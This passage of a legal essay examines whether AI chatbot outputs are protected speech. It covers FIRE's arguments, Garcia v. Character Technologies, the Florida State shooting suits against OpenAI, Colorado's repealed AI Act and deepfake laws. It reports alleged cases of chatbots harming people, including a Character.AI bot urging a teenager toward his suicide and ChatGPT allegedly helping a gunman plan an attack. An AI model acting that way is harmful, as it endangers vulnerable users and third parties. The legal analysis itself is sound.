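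The least helpful precedent for FIRE is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Court held that Mandel had no constitutional right to enter and that, although the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal was enough. Salib treats the case as a guide to how much protection listeners have when the speaker has no rights. On that reading, a good regulatory reason would justify even limits on AI outputs that would fail strict scrutiny if applied to a human author.

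Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the immigration setting determined the outcome of *Mandel*, and that the strength of a listener's right in other settings is an open question. Barthold calls the case "a wash" and leaves it off his list of supporting precedents. Sunstein's reading is more convincing than Salib's. Mandel delivered one of his planned talks by transatlantic telephone, so the government had excluded him without blocking his ideas. In *Lamont*, the government obstructed the ideas themselves and lost. A law against certain AI outputs is more like *Lamont*. A court might also apply intermediate scrutiny, as it usually would for advertising, which the Supreme Court protects largely for the consumer's benefit.

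Salib prefers the weaker test because he worries that a stricter one would weaken AI safety laws. He expects effective laws to restrict outputs directly, for example by forbidding the release of a model that produces the formula for a new chemical weapon until the developer fixes the model. If outputs are protected speech, such a law faces strict scrutiny, and he fears legislators would narrow it until it prevented very little.

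The best reply is that a law like this one could survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass poisoning is as compelling a purpose as a government could have, and a legislature can define a weapon formula fairly precisely. Salib agrees that some narrow rules might pass. His approach also has a drawback, since a test relaxed for weapon formulas would apply to answers about elections too. Barthold's reply is weaker. He dismisses hostile, superhuman AI as speculative, comparing it to a Bond villain who secretly takes over the newspapers, but this does not address Salib's worry about a person misusing an obedient model.

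### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These arguments reached a court after the death of Megan Garcia's son Sewell, who was 14. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange he suggested he could come home to her right away, and the chatbot urged him to. He then killed himself. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

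Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit in January 2025. It cited earlier cases over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference", as Courthouse News (2025) reported. The company relied on the public's right to receive speech and did not claim the chatbot's words as its own expression. That was probably prudent in a case about the harm those words had done, but it left the company's own role unclear, a point that *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, makes with some impatience.

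Garcia replied that words need an intention behind them to count as expression, and that a chatbot has none. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company answered that its characters produce "pure speech", which needs no proof of a particular message. The law clinic TLPC urged the court not to dismiss such a novel case before the parties had developed the facts.

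On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims go forward. She allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, although a party can normally assert only its own. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media, and she thought it had not adequately explained how they were alike. "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," she wrote, and she found Justice Barrett's doubts about AI in *Moody* instructive.

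Conway therefore accepted that users have a right to receive speech but doubted that Character.AI's outputs were speech. The analogy with *Lamont* is weakest here, because nobody in that case questioned whether the *Peking Review* was speech. By limiting her ruling to "at this stage", Conway left the company free to try again with evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose director was one of Garcia's lawyers, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech", which is more than Conway had decided.

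A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the judge can allow an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal, and FIRE filed its brief in support on June 23. FIRE warned that early rulings on a new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), whose broad reading of Section 230 hundreds of courts later adopted. FIRE favors that reading, but feared that *Garcia* would be equally influential. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade association, backed a similar request by Google.

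In July, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that an appeal would require that court to examine Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had called the issue a pure question of law. The parties later settled, as Barthold notes, so no appeals court reviewed her order, which does not bind other judges.

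### Defamation, censorship and defective products

FIRE's cleverest argument in the brief concerns defamation. Only a statement can defame someone, so if a chatbot's output is not speech, it can't defame anyone. Yet people have sued OpenAI and Meta for defamation over their chatbots' output. The argument shows that readers take a chatbot's sentences as statements, but not whose statements they are. It is stronger when applied to public figures, because if output is not speech, the constitutional limits on defamation suits disappear too. The First Amendment would then no longer require a senator whom ChatGPT falsely accused of bribery to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

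The other strong argument is about censorship. FIRE asks whether a government could forbid models to criticise officials, make them leave out the Tuskegee Airmen (Black American pilots of the Second World War), or stop them from drafting leaflets for an incumbent's challengers. Conway's doubt about "words strung together by an LLM" would apply to all of these. FIRE exaggerates when it says the government would have "almost limitless power", because a candidate who hands out a leaflet is speaking, whoever drafted it. Salib, too, would apply some First Amendment test to a law that kept the candidate from getting the draft. But if that test required only a legitimate reason, as in *Mandel*, officials could say they were preventing errors. The Tuskegee example is therefore a good reason to want a stronger right for readers than Salib allows.

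Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the companies had marketed "a defective product that led to her child's death". Garcia was not asking the state to choose a model's opinions. Conway accepted part of the defective-product theory. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

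That distinction is sound, but it can be hard to apply. A jury can assess an app's failure to check a user's age without judging anything the chatbot wrote, but if the defect is that the chatbot was too affectionate, the jury has to decide what the chatbot should have written. FIRE quotes the Illinois judge in the video-game case, who said the idea of fixing a game's features without changing its content was like ordering novelists not to end chapters on cliffhangers. Barthold adds that books and films are products too.

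Courts have usually agreed when the harm came from the words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's information as a defective product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that diagnoses a rash may be closer to a chart, while one that plays a fictional queen is closer to a novel. FIRE also cites *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television had addicted a boy to violence. But a broadcaster sends everyone the same programme and knows nothing about the boy, whereas Character.AI's chatbot was replying to what Sewell had told it, so there is a better reason to impose a duty of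 care than there was in *Zamora*.

Conway could have let much of the case proceed without doubting that the output was speech. She could have assumed that the First Amendment covered the chatbot's replies, allowed the claim about age checks, and asked whether the Constitution barred the claims about what the chatbot wrote. Barthold suggests that a claim of that last kind might survive a First Amendment defense if the plaintiff proved that the chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he thinks the standard should be high.

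### The Florida State University suits

The 2026 suits against OpenAI raise the same issue in cases where a chatbot user allegedly harmed others. In April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded six people at Florida State University. The accused student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on May 10, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack over months of conversation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, accusing them of aiding and abetting mass shooters and of marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August, according to Cross's *Survivor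 of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

The speech defence has come up in Joshi's case, but the court has not ruled on it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi responded that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In Florida's suit, the dispute so far has been over which court should hear the case, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

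What OpenAI knew may also matter to the speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the First Amendment does not protect someone who knowingly helps a murderer. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI makes no such concession, and some of the alleged questions were ordinary. Joshi says Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, which anyone meeting a friend for lunch might ask.

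She also argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a threat, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Such a duty would depend on what Ikner typed, not on how ChatGPT answered, so a ruling that the answers were protected speech would not settle that claim.

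## Lukianoff's argument about knowledge, and the laws he opposes

The lawsuits mostly concern who has rights in an AI's output, but Lukianoff cares about AI mainly because he expects people to use it to find out what is true. He told a House subcommittee that overregulating AI was the most chilling threat the government posed (Lukianoff 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*).

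### From the printing press to AI

Lukianoff begins by arguing that people's senses mislead them, so they approach the truth only through a "necessarily de-centralized" process of testing claims and discarding false ones. Even a remark that looks wrong or useless may therefore be worth having. The printing press, the telegraph, radio and the internet each sped up this process by making information easier to share, and he thinks AI can do more than any of them.

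Lukianoff fears a "regulatory panic". Rules made for "safety" or "alignment" (making a model behave as people want) could let a few Americans decide which questions everyone else may ask. Heavy rules would also entrench a few existing companies, which might win influence over the regulator. He thinks experts share ideological biases and that current models often have them too. Without competing models, the public could end up with "purported official facts" that it cannot trust. He concludes that the development and use of AI should stay decentralised.

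Only part of this argument is constitutional law. If Congress forbade chatbots to discuss the heritability of intelligence, it would be deciding what people may ask, and a court would almost certainly strike down the law. The point about entrenched companies is about policy. A testing rule that cost each developer $10 million might drive out small firms without restricting what any of them could say. That would be a reason for a legislator to vote against the rule, but not for a judge to block it. The claim about progress is also about policy, since the protection courts give a medium, such as video games, does not depend on how much it adds to knowledge.

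In the 2025 R Street Institute essay *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, Lukianoff and his co-authors acknowledge that the printing press led to more witch trials and two centuries of religious war. They think the benefits were worth it, and few people would disagree. But a legislator cannot infer from this whether a modest rule could prevent some of the harm without much loss of knowledge. Lukianoff told Congress that decentralised AI offers a better chance against "Skynet or Big Brother", meaning a rogue machine or an oppressive state, but he did not discuss the misuse by individuals that worries Salib.

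In April 2026 Lukianoff and Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, added a more legal-sounding claim in *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, published by the institute. They say that AI systems consist of words and numbers and are, in an important sense, "made of speech", so free speech is at stake whenever a government tries to control what a model produces.

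This argument applies too broadly. A fraud detector that a bank trained on millions of emails would be made of speech in the same sense, but a rule about when the bank may freeze an account would still not restrict speech. FIRE's arguments about editorial choice and the right to read are better because they concern a model's outputs and the people who want them.

### When companies do the filtering

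A company can also narrow what people learn without government pressure. In Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), Lukianoff and Brendan McCord of the nonprofit Cosmos Institute imagine that an off-label drug might help a child with asthma. Thousands of patients have used the drug successfully, but the family never hears of it because an AI search shows only "approved" treatments.

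Lukianoff and McCord accept that constitutional protections "were built to check governments" and do not cover this problem. FIRE's theory may make the problem harder to solve by law. If the omission is the developer's editorial choice, a statute ordering the developer to mention the drug could violate the First Amendment.

They prefer competition and openness. FIRE and the Cosmos Institute announced $1 million in grants for open-source AI projects. Their suggestions include a model that challenges a user's assumptions, an arena where models debate before a live audience, and a public ledger that would stop anyone from quietly erasing a model's answers. They also admit that almost no one can afford the computing needed to make a true copy of a leading model. The grants can therefore pay for useful tools, but not for a serious competitor to ChatGPT.

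An article in Ripon Forum suggests regular public rankings of AI models. University presidents and board members often ask FIRE how to improve their schools' place in its rankings, and AI companies might respond to the same pressure. Rankings would not require the government to decide which answers are true.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Lukianoff's main example of bad regulation is Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024 while asking legislators to improve it. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as whether someone got a job, a loan, a home or a place at college.

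If a bank had bought a system to score mortgage applications, the developer would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, even if unintentional, and give the bank information about the system. The bank would have had its own duty of care and would have had to write a risk management plan and complete regular impact assessments. Lukianoff and Goldstein (2025) explain in *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie* that compliance would have created a presumption of reasonable care, which the state could try to rebut. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

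Lukianoff and his FIRE colleague Adam Goldstein argue that developers would respond by training models to avoid uncomfortable truths. They say a cautious company would soften any answer that might later be used against it, and that society would be "teaching machines to lie to us".

This argument depends on the law's effects beyond the decisions it covers. FIRE excludes automated scoring of job and college applications from its free-speech claim, and mortgage scoring is much the same. But a bank and a sociologist may use the same language model. If the developer makes its answers about race evasive to avoid trouble over loans, the sociologist gets worse answers about crime statistics. The concern is reasonable, but Lukianoff and his co-authors give no example of a developer changing a model because of Colorado's law. A developer might instead train a separate version for banks.

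The law exempted chatbots that just answered questions, but only if their usage policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. The exemption suggests that legislators were not mainly trying to control research or conversation. But companies had to restrict speech to qualify, and that condition would have been a better target for FIRE than the rules on mortgage scores.

### The library and the bigot

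Lukianoff and his co-authors compare these laws to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed books there before discriminating against a couple. The comparison works for a landlord who asks ChatGPT about the history of segregation and then turns away Black tenants. It works less well for a bank that asks an AI system to score a particular applicant and acts on the score, because that system resembles a consultant hired to help choose customers.

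The First Amendment does not always protect an information provider from discrimination law. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from printing most job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. Employers did the hiring, but the columns helped them discriminate illegally. An AI system that ranks job candidates is more directly involved in hiring than those columns were.

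Lukianoff would rather rely on existing civil-rights law. The 2025 R Street Institute essay cites a 2023 statement by four federal agencies that existing law applies to automated systems. This is a fair argument against passing duplicate laws, but federal employment and housing law can also cover unintentional discrimination, so relying on it would not remove the pressure that worries him. Existing law may also be a weaker substitute than it was in 2023, because President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority.

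Lukianoff and his co-authors object to paperwork on more practical grounds. They compare impact assessments to the "Precrime" police in *Minority Report*, who arrest people before they offend. They also cite a European estimate that the EU's AI Act would normally add 5 to 15 per cent to a company's spending on AI. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and they suggest that costs could now be higher. These costs are a good reason to write a simpler law, but not a reason for a court to strike one down.

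Texas passed a simpler law. Lukianoff had attacked an earlier draft that would have penalised negligence, but the version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 requires intent to discriminate. Under that version, unequal results alone do not prove intent. Lukianoff and Goldstein report penalties of up to $200,000, or $40,000 a day for continuing violations. They acknowledge the intent requirement, yet argue that developers under either state's law must anticipate "every conceivable disparate impact". That claim is plausible for Colorado but hard to reconcile with the Texas law.

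### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. xAI brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI's free-speech theories were that the Colorado AI Act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech.

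xAI objected that the law promoted Colorado's views on race. The law exempted discrimination that was meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI could say that the state had taken a side. But a lender that favours some applicants is deciding who gets a loan, and the more natural objection is unequal treatment. The Justice Department (2026) made that objection when it moved to join the suit on xAI's side, alleging a violation of the Equal Protection Clause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributed the speech argument to the department as well, but the department's announcement mentions only equal protection.

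Colorado did little to defend the law. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser's remark that the bill was "really problematic". On April 27, after all three parties asked for a pause, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block the law while the case continues.

The legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. From January 2027, a bank that uses AI in a mortgage decision must tell the applicant that it does. If the bank refuses the loan, it must explain the AI's role within 30 days. It must also let the applicant correct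 wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for human review. The new law excludes language systems that people use solely to get information, so most of Lukianoff's argument about distorted answers does not apply to it.

The suit continued after the repeal because the pause also covers the replacement law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) let xAI seek an injunction within 28 days of final rules "or any legislation that may replace" the old law. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new statute and expected a motion by June 11, although the wording could also mean 28 days from the new law's final rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still on hold in October and that Weiser would hold a hearing on the rules on October 26. No court had ruled on the speech claim by then.

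### Federal limits on state laws

Lukianoff also wants Congress to limit what states can do. The 2025 R Street Institute essay endorses a national framework and quotes Thierer's proposal that Congress "comprehensively preempt" (override) state rules that interfere with interstate AI commerce and speech. Thierer's fallback is a temporary moratorium on new AI mandates. In 2026, Thierer and Lukianoff counted almost 1,700 AI laws proposed that year, though they said many were narrow.

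This is a policy position, since the First Amendment does not require Congress to replace fifty sets of state rules with one. Many state officials oppose it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says that 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

Federal preemption is in tension with Lukianoff's case for decentralisation. It would spare small developers a lot of paperwork, but a national standard for what models may say would give one administration influence over every model. A safer form of preemption would block state laws without giving federal officials similar power.

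Lukianoff recognises that either party could abuse such a power. He and Thierer tell conservatives who dislike biased models not to build "a right-coded censorship machine to fight a left-coded one". FIRE applied the same principle when it criticised the Missouri attorney general, a Republican, over ChatGPT's ranking of Trump. The warning is also relevant to the Justice Department, which complained when it joined xAI's suit that Colorado was pushing companies towards "a radical, far left worldview". FIRE would make the same objection if the state preferred a conservative worldview.

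### Two laws on deepfakes

Courts have said more about laws that target deepfakes. *Kohls v. Bonta* began after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in 2024 with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then restricted deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law exempted parodies that carried a label, but the required lettering was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen.

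Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as answering false content with more speech. The case fits FIRE's theory well because Kohls was plainly the speaker and the subject was an election. Mendez did not have to decide whether unedited AI output is speech. He also rejected a companion law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes, but he did so because it conflicted with Section 230.

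Kohls has had less success in Minnesota, where the Eighth Circuit declined in February 2026 to block the state's election deepfake law while his challenge continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026).

*xAI v. Ellison* concerns another Minnesota law, which bars companies from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported xAI in this case too.

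On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI's delay of almost three months suggested it did not fear irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* confirms that he did not assess whether xAI was likely to win.

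xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider the likely outcome before granting such relief, so it is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI, but it does not settle the speech claim.

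That claim will be harder to win than Kohls's. Minnesota argues that because xAI is challenging the whole law, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. xAI can cite a satirist who wants a realistic picture of a naked president for a joke about the emperor's new clothes, while the state can cite fake nudes of schoolgirls. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. But that law punished the person who shared an image, and the new one regulates the tool that makes it. FIRE generally prefers punishing people who misuse the tools, and xAI has begun suing users who it says evade Grok's safeguards.

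### Which rules FIRE's theory reaches

FIRE's argument is strongest when a state bans a viewpoint, such as criticism of officials. FIRE explicitly opposes such bans, and ordinary First Amendment doctrine supports that position once a court accepts that the amendment covers AI outputs.

FIRE also opposes government-written labels on AI-generated content, but the strength of this objection depends more on the details of each law. A label that covers a parody changes what the parodist is saying. A factual notice that a bank used AI to assess a loan interferes much less, and courts often review such rules leniently. California's law on disclosing training data falls between the two. A district court refused to block it at xAI's request, and the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest", a phrase from the test for intermediate scrutiny, according to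 Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. FIRE's theory does not show that every such disclosure requirement should face strict scrutiny.

FIRE objects to age checks that make people prove their identity before using a chatbot. In his testimony, Lukianoff mentioned FIRE's challenge to a Utah law that required age verification of all social media users. The Supreme Court weakened the general argument against age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld them for pornography sites, which carried material that states may keep from minors. An age check for sexual role-play with a chatbot therefore seems to have a good chance of surviving, while one for asking about the French Revolution does not.

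In his testimony, Lukianoff criticises rules made in the name of safety but does not discuss requiring tests before a model is released. His theory implies that the strength of the speech claim depends on what the test measures. If a regulator could block a model for giving unpatriotic answers, the test would be censorship. If the test checked only whether the model could break into a power company's network, FIRE would have a much weaker speech claim, though Lukianoff might still object that the cost favours large firms. A test of whether the model gives instructions for making nerve gas would fall somewhere in between, as it would under a licence for model weights.

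FIRE's theory applies least to rules on what AI agents do. Because FIRE limits its claim to expressive uses, a state could presumably forbid an agent from emptying someone's bank account, even though the agent works by writing commands. But a law against the same agent publishing its owner's essay about banking reform would restrict the owner's speech.
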